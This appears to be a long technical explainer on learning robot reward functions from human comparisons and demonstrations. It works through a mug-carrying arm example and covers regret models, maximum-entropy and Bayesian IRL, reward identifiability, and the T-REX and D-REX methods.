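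Suppose the arm lifts the mug smoothly, then swings too close to the seated person, and the rater rejects the clip. Training lowers the predicted reward for both the lift and the swing. The lift's reward recovers only if similar lifts also appear in clips that raters chose, because training on those clips raises it again. If every lift in the data comes just before a bad swing, the network can't learn from the comparisons which of the two led raters to reject the clips.

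In practice the separation is often poor. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a standard method predicted almost flat rewards within each clip, although the true rewards rose and fell. *PRIMT* (2025) reports that reward models captured people's preferences between trajectories but gave noisy rewards to individual steps. A model can therefore predict people's choices well and still work poorly for reinforcement learning, which relies on the rewards of single steps.

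Shorter clips leave fewer steps that could explain a choice. *Preference Transformer* (2023) keeps the clip length but replaces the sum Σ r_t with Σ w_t r_t, where the weight w_t represents how much step t mattered to the judgement. *PEARL* (2023), a method for robot arms, gives the full model, in which each r_t can depend on everything in the clip up to that step and each w_t can depend on the entire clip. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns the rewards and weights from the comparisons.

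*Preference Transformer* outperformed earlier preference models on navigation, walking and robot-arm tasks, and it gave more weight to events that were critical to people's decisions. But it learns the weights from the same whole-clip answers, and *Search-Based Credit Assignment* argues that this makes the weights hard to interpret. It proposes instead weighting each step by comparing it with expert behaviour. This adds information that the answers lack, but it requires someone to demonstrate the task, which comparisons are often meant to avoid.

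### Summed reward and regret

The assumption that people add up the rewards in a clip has a more basic problem. Two clips might each show the mug arm for two seconds, well away from the person. In the first, the arm moves towards the delivery spot, and in the second it moves away from it at the same speed. The arm loses two points in each clip, so the standard model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one, but almost anyone would choose the first.

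Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a in that state and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a clip is

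regret = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)],

and the probability of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A)))). When actions have predictable results, the sum simplifies to

regret = V\*(start) − (summed reward + V\*(end)).

The arm that moves towards its goal has a regret of 0. The other arm has wasted two seconds and needs two more to get back, so its regret is 4, and the model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

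The two models can also predict opposite answers. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends just before the crash, and another of a car that scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. The first clip has the higher summed reward because its car hasn't touched the wall, but the second has the lower regret.

The models differ mostly on trajectory fragments. If two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, the models give identical probabilities. This applies to the choice between the mug arm's two complete routes.

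### What people's answers look like

To test the models, Knox and colleagues needed people whose reward function they knew, so they taught Mechanical Turk participants a delivery game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Every move cost money, the destination paid $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. After removing participants who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people about clips of a few moves each.

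The average loss on answers not used for fitting was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret fits better, but neither model fits closely, since a loss of 0.57 means the model typically gave the observed answer a probability of about 57%. Ties account for part of the loss, because no model of this kind can get below 0.69 on them. In a second check, among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

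With few answers to train on, fitting by regret led to near-optimal driving more often than fitting by summed reward, but with large training sets both models always did. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving when that part was left out.

Regret has two drawbacks for robotics. The person has to recognise good decisions, which is easier for a van on a grid than for an arm with seven joints. During fitting, the program also has to work out the best possible behaviour under each reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated this using a set of policies prepared in advance.

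*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges that regret describes people's choices better than summed reward does, but reports that regret takes too much computation for its realistic tasks. It therefore simulates answers using summed reward, and compares only full trajectories with the same start and end states, where summed reward is a safer substitute for regret. Comparing full trajectories makes credit assignment harder, which the paper suggests may cause some of the noise in its results.

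### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) suggests why methods that assume people compare summed reward have succeeded, even if people judge by regret. The summed-reward and regret models both compare two sums over time steps, so a program that fits a number to each step will fit whatever people were adding up. If they were adding up regret, the program learns its negative, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), known as the *optimal advantage*, and the engineer then uses it as a reward.

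If the advantage is learned perfectly, this mistake does not change the best behaviour. The best action in every state scores exactly 0 and every worse action scores less, so a robot that maximises the total picks the same actions as it would under the true reward. It may even learn faster, because it can identify the best action from the immediate score alone. In small grid worlds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did learn faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward.

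Small errors can still cause bad behavior, however, if the robot can affect how long an attempt lasts. If the mug arm can circle back to where it started and the errors along the loop add up to +0.1, it can collect unlimited reward by circling forever. If every loop has a negative total, the arm gains by ending the attempt, possibly by dropping the mug if that ends it.

Knox and colleagues compared using the learned advantage as a reward with choosing the action that has the highest learned advantage in each state, which needs no further reinforcement learning. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could tell which method would do better from the total learned advantage around the highest-scoring loop of states and from whether the truly optimal policy ended the task.

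A partial remedy is to extend clips past the end of the task with steps that earn zero. This pulled the best score in each state towards zero, though not all the way. Another common practice is to make every attempt equally long. By default, the imitation library stops with an error if attempts differ in length, because when an attempt ends can reveal information about the reward. Neither remedy justifies blindly trusting the summed-reward model for a robot whose task ends on success or on an accident, and Knox and colleagues warn against doing so.

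### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same kind of delivery game to try to steer people towards judging clips by summed reward or by regret. In one experiment, they showed participants each clip's summed reward or its regret. They didn't tell participants to use the number, but the participants' answers moved towards the ones it implied. This can't work for a real robot, because computing either number requires the reward function that the answers are supposed to reveal.

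Training, given to groups of ten, avoids this problem. The training in regret did not carry over to a new game, but untrained participants in that game already followed regret more closely than trained participants followed summed reward.

Answers that fitted a model more closely did not always lead to a better reward function. In the original game, participants trained in summed reward gave answers that fitted the model well, but the rewards learned from those answers led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to the model, under which different reward functions can produce the same answers.

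Rewording the question takes almost no effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards summed reward by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" in the same game had no significant effect, though with only nine people per group, a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting judgements of both outcomes and decisions. Judgements of outcomes can teach a program that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judgements of decisions can teach it that buying the ticket was a mistake. They leave robot trials to future work.

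## How comparison learning and inverse reinforcement learning share one model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a person's demonstrations, while comparison learning infers it from the trajectories a person picks. Both can use the same exponential rule to relate the person's choices to the reward. IRL researchers first assumed that demonstrators make no mistakes, and arrived at this rule in stages.

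### Finding a reward that explains behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the simplest case, the program knows the agent's entire policy. If the policy is optimal, the agent can't gain by taking a different action once and then going back to the policy. When the number of states is finite, this condition is a set of linear inequalities, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains for non-specialists:

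(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward of each state, and P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The number γ is below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the policy. The inequality therefore compares the values of the states the policy leads to with the values of the states action a leads to.

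Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell preferred those with a large gap between the best action and the next best, and with small rewards overall. In practice a program has only some trajectories, not the whole policy. Their algorithm for this case starts with a guess at the reward, then alternates between finding the best policy for the current reward and adjusting the reward so that the demonstrations score better than the policies found so far.

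### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a robot to perform as well as the expert, even if it never learned the expert's exact reward. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The expected return of a policy then depends only on its *feature expectations*, the average total of each feature. For the mug arm, these are the average duration and the average time spent near the person. If the robot's averages match the expert's, their expected returns are equal whatever the weights are.

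Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with a random policy and repeats two steps. It first finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then runs reinforcement learning with those weights and adds the resulting policy to the list. When the margin falls below a small number ε, at least one policy on the list scores within ε of the expert under the expert's unknown reward. Abbeel and Ng proved that this happens after a limited number of rounds, but each round requires a complete run of reinforcement learning.

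The guarantee is relative to the expert's performance, so a robot that matches an operator slowed by an awkward controller will be just as slow.

### Allowing for mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the perfect expert with one who usually picks good actions. The probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α Q\*(s, a)),

where Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking the action and then behaving optimally, and α represents confidence in the expert. Bayes' rule turns the expert's actions into a probability distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the earlier method of Ng and Russell is a special case. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, that method returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards near zero.

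A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied an exponential rule to whole trajectories. They started from a gap in feature matching, which is that many different mixtures of trajectories have the same feature averages. They chose the mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one that still matches, because any other would favour some trajectories for no reason in the data. If each action has a predictable result, the probability of a trajectory τ is

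P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(R(τ′)),

where R is the return and the sum covers every trajectory that the demonstrator could have produced.

The mug example needs a third trajectory to show how this works. Trajectory E rushes across in 5 seconds and stays within 30 cm of the person throughout. If A, B and E are the only possibilities, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Trajectory | Return if *w* = 1 | Probability | Return if *w* = 2 | Probability |
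|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (direct) | −8 | 0.665 | −10 | 0.268 |
| B (detour) | −9 | 0.245 | −9 | 0.730 |
| E (rushed) | −10 | 0.090 | −15 | 0.002 |

The program fits the weights by adjusting them until the feature averages predicted by the formula match the demonstrator's. Suppose someone demonstrates B three times and A once, and *w* can take any value. The demonstrations average 0.5 seconds near the person. The formula predicts 1.78 seconds if *w* = 1 and 0.55 if *w* = 2, so the program keeps raising *w* until the prediction falls to 0.5, at about *w* = 2.06.

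Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS recordings of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The method's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes. The figure was 77.3% for the action-by-action rule that Ramachandran and Amir used, and 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

### From every trajectory to two

Under the maximum-entropy formula, a demonstration is a Boltzmann-rational choice from all feasible trajectories. A comparison is the same choice from two. If the demonstrator's options shrink to A and B, the probability of B becomes its share of what is left:

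P(B) / (P(A) + P(B)) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Z cancels because it divides every term, which leaves the Bradley-Terry model. For *w* = 1, the table gives 0.245 / (0.665 + 0.245) = 0.27, the same probability as for a direct comparison.

The two kinds of evidence can therefore be measured on one scale. With *w* = 1 and *w* = 2 equally likely at the start, a demonstration of B raises the probability of *w* = 2 to

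0.730 / (0.730 + 0.245) = 0.75,

while choosing B over A in a comparison raises it to 0.73. The demonstration is slightly stronger evidence because the person also passed up E, which is a little more tempting when *w* = 1. A demonstration of E would reduce the probability of *w* = 2 to 0.02, and no single comparison of A with B could do that.

The cancellation works only if the rule applies to whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two places. The first junction leads either to route 3 or to a second junction, where routes 1 and 2 separate. Their formula gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action rule splits the probability at each junction, so it gives route 3 a half and the others a quarter each. If we keep only its predictions for routes 1 and 3, route 3 is twice as likely as route 1, but Bradley-Terry makes them equally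 likely.

Ramachandran and Amir's rule is closer to the regret model of comparisons. Subtracting the optimal value V\*(s) from Q\*(s, a) gives the negative of the regret for that step, and it does not change the rule's probabilities because V\*(s) is the same for every action in a state. Maximum-entropy IRL thus corresponds to comparing summed rewards, and Bayesian IRL has a similar relation to comparing regret.

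Chance also complicates the link. If motors sometimes respond late, a person comparing clips can pick the one where the motor happened to respond on time, but a demonstrator can choose only actions. Ziebart and colleagues handled this by multiplying exp(R) by the probabilities of the chance events and assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, accounts for the demonstrator not knowing future outcomes. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that in this version the Bradley-Terry form applies to choices between the actions available in a state, rather than between whole trajectories. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this version is almost identical to models that economists use to study people's decisions over time.

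The correspondence is even looser for short clips. The clips that Christiano and colleagues used generally began in different states, whereas a demonstrator starts from one state and chooses where to go. So although the formula is the same, the two clips in a pair are not a subset of any demonstrator's options.

### Corrections, off switches and other choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the same idea to most other ways in which people influence robots. Their model needs a set of options C that the person chose from and a *grounding function* ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability of choosing option c is

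P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum covers every option c′ in C, r is the reward of a whole trajectory and β is the person's rationality. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

| Feedback | The person's options | Robot behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
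| Pushing the arm | Every push the person could have made | The planned path, bent smoothly by the push |
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Stopping there, or finishing the planned path |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction they might have given | Any trajectory that fits, all equally likely |
| Praise or blame | One or the other | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

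Suppose the seated person switches off the mug arm as it swings towards them. Under this model, they have chosen a trajectory where the arm stops in place over one where it continues. The robot can learn about *w* from that choice instead of just stopping.

If β is very large, the person always picks the best option and the probabilities become constraints on the reward. The chosen trajectory in a comparison must have at least as much reward as the rejected one, and a demonstration must have at least as much as every alternative. The second constraint is the perfect-expert assumption that IRL started with.

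Every kind of feedback provides a probability for the same reward function, so a program can multiply the probabilities if it assumes the pieces of feedback are independent, as it does for several comparisons. It can also calculate which kind of feedback would be most informative to request next. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best at first, when the program had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning the estimate.

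### Why comparisons are easier to fit

Considering all options takes far more computation than considering two. An arm that makes 20 decisions, each with three possibilities, has about 3.5 billion trajectories, and Z must include all of them for every reward the program considers.

Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing trajectories by working backwards from the final states, adding up the exponentiated rewards for each state, and then working forwards to find how often the demonstrator should visit each one. This is efficient for a road map, but it needs a known model of how actions change the state, and the computation has to cover every state. Even on a map of 300,000 road segments, they limited the sum to reasonably good routes to save time. Bayesian IRL also takes a lot of computation, because Q\* changes with the reward. Ramachandran and Amir reduced this work by moving between similar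 rewards and repairing the previous optimal policy instead of solving each problem from scratch.

A robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions, so neither method applies directly. Researchers have approximated Z near the demonstration or estimated it from a sample of trajectories. Poor samples can distort the reward, because Z depends mostly on the trajectories with the highest returns, which the program can't identify in advance.

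The probability of a person's answer to a comparison depends only on the returns of the two trajectories, so fitting the reward is ordinary classification and needs no model of the robot. Christiano and colleagues needed reinforcement learning to train the policy, but not to calculate this probability. The regret model lacks this advantage because, like Bayesian IRL, it requires the best behaviour under each candidate reward.

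Some methods get the same saving by turning demonstrations into comparisons. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) made slightly altered copies of each trajectory a person showed and trained a neural network to score the original higher than the copies. They used the same network for corrections and rankings, then found the robot's path with an optimiser instead of reinforcement learning. In experiments with real robot arms, their method learned people's tasks more accurately than the alternatives, especially for tasks the robot's designers had not anticipated.

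But nearby copies may leave out the most important alternative. If someone demonstrates the detour B and every copy also stays more than 30 cm from the seated person, the copies provide no information about *w*. The direct route A would provide some, but it differs too much from B to be one of the copies.

### Teaching as a game

All these methods assume that the person picks what is best for the task. Someone who knows that a robot is learning may instead pick what teaches it the most. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of making coffee. Demonstrating the quickest way to make a cup teaches the robot poorly, because it doesn't show where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

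"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes learning as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows the reward function, which gives the human a reason to teach it and the robot a reason to learn it. If the robot learns that the human wants coffee, its goal is for the human to get coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

One of their examples shows why the best demonstration for the task can teach a robot badly. A human makes two items, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. If θ = 0.52, a human working alone should make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot using standard IRL would conclude from the two paperclips only that θ is above 0.5. If it began with every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, its average estimate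 would now be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human made one of each, the robot would infer that θ = 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the human 0.04 in the first round but gains 3.2 in the second.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour in order to teach. But people may not be good at teaching this way. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that in more complicated robot tasks, performing the task well could be easier than teaching it optimally, because a teacher must also consider how the robot learns.

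### What counts as inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about whether learning from comparisons is a form of IRL. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation*, da Silva, Costa and Lima (2006) called it a variant of IRL. They replaced the expert with an evaluator who can't perform the task or write down the reward but can tell which of two policies is better. Each answer gives a linear inequality on the feature weights, and the algorithm keeps asking until further answers would not change the best policy. In a simulated rescue mission with a program as the evaluator, this took between 3 and 28 questions, depending on the robot and the objective. An article in *The Gradient* similarly described an extension of IRL that learns from behaviour people can recognise but not demonstrate.

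The term inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) sometimes refers to learning from comparisons that no person made. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) applies a Bradley-Terry loss to hospital patient records and calls the method IRL. It forms the pairs from patient outcomes, treating the trajectories of patients who went into shock as the worse ones.

Other researchers use the term "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) only for learning from demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues do this, and treat comparisons as a separate kind of feedback within their general model. Christiano and colleagues also use the term for demonstrations, but add that their own method could be seen as an instance of cooperative IRL in which the human can only state preferences. However, they model each answer as a plain judgement and don't account for people who answer strategically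 in order to teach.

Using "inverse reinforcement learning" broadly enough to include learning from comparisons makes some sense, since choosing a clip is also behaviour that reveals a reward. However, it can lead readers to expect guarantees that don't carry over. Abbeel and Ng could guarantee performance close to the expert's because they had an expert to match. A set of comparisons may contain no good trajectories, only pairs in which one is less bad than the other.

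### Where the shared model breaks down

People may not be equally reliable at demonstrations and comparisons, even though one formula covers both. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recommends estimating β from real data for each kind of feedback, and finds that overestimating people's rationality can severely damage the learned reward. In the mug example, if the demonstrator's true β is 0.5, a demonstration of B should raise the probability of *w* = 2 to only 0.66. A program that assumes β = 1 would raise it to 0.75 and become more overconfident with each further demonstration.

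The same work finds that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people act very suboptimally, even if β is the same for both. One reason is that bad options can greatly outnumber good ones. Suppose there are also 1,000 clumsy ways to carry the mug, each taking 12 seconds without coming near the person. Each is unlikely, but with β = 1 the formula gives them a combined probability of 92% if *w* = 1 and 97% if *w* = 2. Seeing one of them would move the probability of *w* = 2 only from 0.5 to 0.51. A comparison between A and B excludes the clumsy options, so it would still move the probability to 0.73 or 0.27, depending on the answer.

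A demonstration can also mislead because the program has to guess what else the operator could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward. Suppose the operator's controller can't manage the detour, leaving only A and E, and the operator demonstrates A. This is very weak evidence for *w* = 2, because A is the more considerate route, and the probability of *w* = 2 is 0.53. A program that assumes B was also possible would lower that probability to 0.29, treating the operator's lack of skill as a lack of concern for the seated person. Comparisons avoid this mistake because the program chose both options.

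People may want different things when they demonstrate and when they judge. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people with limited abilities will probably avoid strategies in which a small mistake has serious consequences. An operator with an unsteady hand might keep the mug far from the seated person, though they would be happy for a steadier robot to pass closer. Demonstrations can also be less cautious than what people want from the robot, as with the drivers who want a self-driving car to be more timid than they are. In such cases, multiplying the probabilities from both kinds of feedback would produce a compromise between two reward functions, and the robot might satisfy neither.

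## What demonstrations and comparisons can each reveal about a reward

Even a thousand perfect demonstrations of the mug arm's direct route wouldn't let a program work out the reward, because many rewards make that route optimal. One of them is zero everywhere, which makes every route equally good.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible after unlimited demonstrations or unlimited comparisons. They excluded the zero reward by assuming that a perfect demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Any action the demonstrator never takes must then be worse than the ones it does take, which can't be true if every reward is zero. Many other rewards remain possible under this assumption.

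### Scaling, offsets and potential shaping

Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A constant offset adds the same number to the reward at every step. Potential shaping is less obvious. It starts with any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

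where γ is the discount on later rewards and the potential is zero once the task has ended. The robot earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays it back if the potential falls. Over a complete attempt the bonuses cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which the robot can't influence. The best policy therefore stays the same.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant to the reward is a form of shaping. If every state has potential k, each step's reward changes by (γ − 1)k, so γ = 0.9 and k = −10 add one point per step. In a task that ends, the potential has to return to zero at the end, so a constant offset is no longer a form of shaping and can change the best behaviour. If we add two points per second to the mug arm's reward, each second away from the person earns a net one point, and the arm earns the most by never delivering the mug.

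In one example of shaping, the potential of each state is minus the number of seconds the arm would need to finish by the direct route. The starting state has a potential of −6, so without discounting, every complete route gains six points. With *w* = 2, the returns of the direct route and the detour rise from −10 and −9 to −4 and −3. The gap is still one point, so a person still picks the detour with probability 0.73.

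Comparisons of short clips can distinguish the two rewards, although comparisons of complete routes can't. Under the original reward, the two-second clip of the arm moving towards the delivery spot has the same return as the clip of it moving away. Under the shaped reward, their returns are 0 and −4, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

### What each kind of evidence leaves undetected

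The table lists the main results of Skalse and colleagues. They assume that imperfect demonstrators follow one of the exponential rules common in IRL, and that people who compare trajectories follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Change to the reward | Perfect demonstrations | Imperfect demonstrations | Whole-trajectory comparisons | Segment comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Undetected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
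| Constant offset, task never ends | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected | Detected if lengths differ |
| Potential shaping | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected if all starting states have the same potential | Detected |
| Moving reward between chance outcomes | Undetected | Undetected | Detected | Detected |
| Other changes that keep the same best actions | Undetected | Detected | Detected | Detected |

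Segment comparisons reveal the most about a reward, but only under strong assumptions. The program needs the person's rationality β to determine the scale of the reward. The person also has to compare segments of every length, including empty ones. Most robot studies show clips of equal length, so they can't detect a constant added to the reward at every step.

The most doubtful assumption is that people compare segments by adding up the rewards in each. Knox and colleagues found that regret, the shortfall from the best possible decisions, predicted people's answers better than summed reward did. Potential shaping doesn't change regret, so if people judge segments by regret, their comparisons can't detect shaping either, and comparisons lose much of their advantage over demonstrations.

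People who sometimes make mistakes provide more information about a reward than people who never do. If someone picks the detour over the direct route 73% of the time, the program can calculate that the detour is better by one point, but if they always pick it, the program learns only that it is better.

The size of the gap between returns matters when the robot has to take risks. Suppose a shortcut has a return of −6 if it goes well, a detour has a return of −9, and bumping the person on the shortcut gives a lower return than either. This ranking doesn't determine whether the shortcut is worth a 10% chance of a bump. If a bump brings the return to −16, the shortcut averages −7 and is better than the detour, but if a bump brings it to −46, the shortcut averages −10 and is worse.

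In practice, people's mistaken answers won't reveal how bad an accident is. If the bump is at −16, the model predicts that people will prefer the bump to the detour in about one of 1,100 answers. If it is at −46, the model predicts that they will almost never prefer it. Nobody will collect enough answers to measure that difference directly. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles would determine the returns up to scale and a constant, but a clip shows only one outcome, not the odds.

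### When the robot or its surroundings change

An undetected change in the reward is harmless if it never affects what the robot does. In a fixed environment, most of the evidence in the table is enough to find an optimal policy. Problems arise when engineers learn the reward in one setting and use it in another, such as simulation and then a physical robot.

Moving reward between chance outcomes then becomes dangerous. Suppose the shortcut leads to a bump 10% of the time on the table where people give demonstrations and 50% of the time on a narrower table. The detour carries a 9-point penalty on both tables.

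| Reward | Clean shortcut | Shortcut with a bump | Average, 10% bumps | Average, 50% bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −6 | −16 | −7 | −11 |
| Learned | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

On the first table, the shortcut has the same average reward under both reward functions, so a demonstrator would act the same way under either, and no number of demonstrations there can distinguish them. On the narrower table, the arm should take the detour, but with the learned reward it takes the shortcut and bumps the person half the time. Comparisons would have prevented this, because people shown a clean run and a bump would nearly always choose the clean run, while the learned reward implies they would choose each equally often.

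Skalse and colleagues proved, more generally, that if an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new setting, a reward that fits the original demonstrations perfectly can give that action any average value there. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on an action's outcome, as a penalty for a bump does.

Potential shaping is safer because it preserves the best policy in every environment, provided the reward function takes the next state as an input. Many reward models, including the one Christiano and colleagues trained, take only the current observation and action. Such a model can still contain shaping if actions have predictable results, because the action then determines the next state. But with a worn motor or a heavier mug, the same action leads to a different state, and the shaping bonuses may no longer cancel.

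Scaling a reward does not by itself change the best policy. The scale matters if engineers add another term, such as a torque penalty, because it affects the balance between the reward and that term. Both scale and offset matter when engineers compare a learned cost with a fixed safety limit.

### How people drive and how they want to be driven

All of this assumes that the demonstrator acts according to the reward the robot should have. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile route with a steering wheel and pedals. In the second, they rode in a simulated autonomous car that performed four driving tasks, each in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

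The researchers didn't tell the students that one of the styles was theirs. They also changed the scenery and smoothed the steering, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving by its quirks. They scored how defensive each style was using measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred styles were significantly more defensive than the students' own (p = 0.012). However, the difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one task the students preferred a slightly more aggressive style than their own. The test also treated several ratings from the same person as independent, so the p-value may make the result look stronger than it is.

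Asking people to describe their driving wouldn't have helped. On each task, 80% to 93% of people preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but about half or more misidentified their own style. When the car replayed one student's own driving, the student felt that it "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

The simulator didn't move. The students also had only four styles to choose from, so the study can't show exactly how they wanted the car to drive. A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), supports the main finding. Only some of its participants wanted a car that drove as they did, and most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. It adds that people may accept more aggressive driving once they trust these cars.

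This is worse for IRL than ordinary noise, because more demonstrations only make the program more confident in a reward that undervalues distance. Comparisons avoid the problem because people judge the ride they would get.

### How rankings let a robot surpass its demonstrator

Standard IRL fits a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so the robot usually does about as well as the demonstrator. Ranking the demonstrations can let it do better. Suppose three people carry the mug along the same safe route in 20, 15 and 12 seconds, and someone ranks the faster runs higher. A reward of −1 per second explains the ranking and gives a nine-second run a higher return than any of the demonstrations.

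But a reward that peaks at 12 seconds fits the ranking equally well. The robot improves on the fastest person only if the program picks a reward that keeps rising as times get shorter, and the ranking gives no reason to pick that one. Rankings do rule out the zero reward, because it scores every run the same.

Brown, Goo and colleagues built this idea into a method called T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). They trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning, saved the policies at intervals, and used only runs from the early, poor policies as demonstrations, ranked by the true reward. T-REX then cut 5,000 random pairs of 50-step segments from these runs and, in each pair, labelled the segment from the higher-ranked run as better. Some of these labels are wrong because a good run can contain a bad moment,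 but the cutting turns a dozen or so demonstrations into thousands of training examples.

T-REX fits a neural network to the labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to maximize the average output of five such networks, minus a standard penalty on large torques. This training requires no further answers from people.

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, two of the three simulated tasks, the robots ran farther than in the best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality. On the third, the four-legged Ant, the learned reward tracked the true one less closely, and the robot did worse than the demonstrator when given the better set of demonstrations. T-REX also beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, more than doubling the demonstration's score in four of them.

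Extrapolation can fail. In Pong, the network learned to assign higher reward to long games without a clear winner, probably because better demonstrations had lasted longer. In Hero, the policy scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted scores poorly, but the policy accidentally found a repeatable trick that earned about 40 times the best demonstration's score.

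Real rankings contain errors too. In tests on Hopper, T-REX still worked when about 15% of pairs were in the wrong order. When Mechanical Turk workers compared the Atari demonstrations, their majority answers were correct for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

If every policy's expected return under the learned reward is within *e* of its true value, the policy that scores best under the learned reward is at most 2*e* worse than the truly best policy. The robot is then certain to surpass any demonstrator who falls short of the best by more than 2*e*, so a poor demonstrator is much easier to beat than a good one. But the error bound *e* has to hold even for behaviour better than anything in the ranking, and that can't be checked from the demonstrations.

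### Rankings without a person

T-REX still needs someone to rank the demonstrations. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduced its successor, D-REX, which needs no human rankings. D-REX trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then runs it with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions. It ranks the noisier runs lower and passes the ranking to T-REX.

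This works if noise reliably makes behaviour worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that it may not in more complex tasks. An operator might habitually steer the mug arm too close to the seated person. A little noise could then push the arm away, but D-REX would rank that more considerate run lower. It also can't discover that drivers want a gentler ride than their own driving gives, because no person has judged any of the runs.

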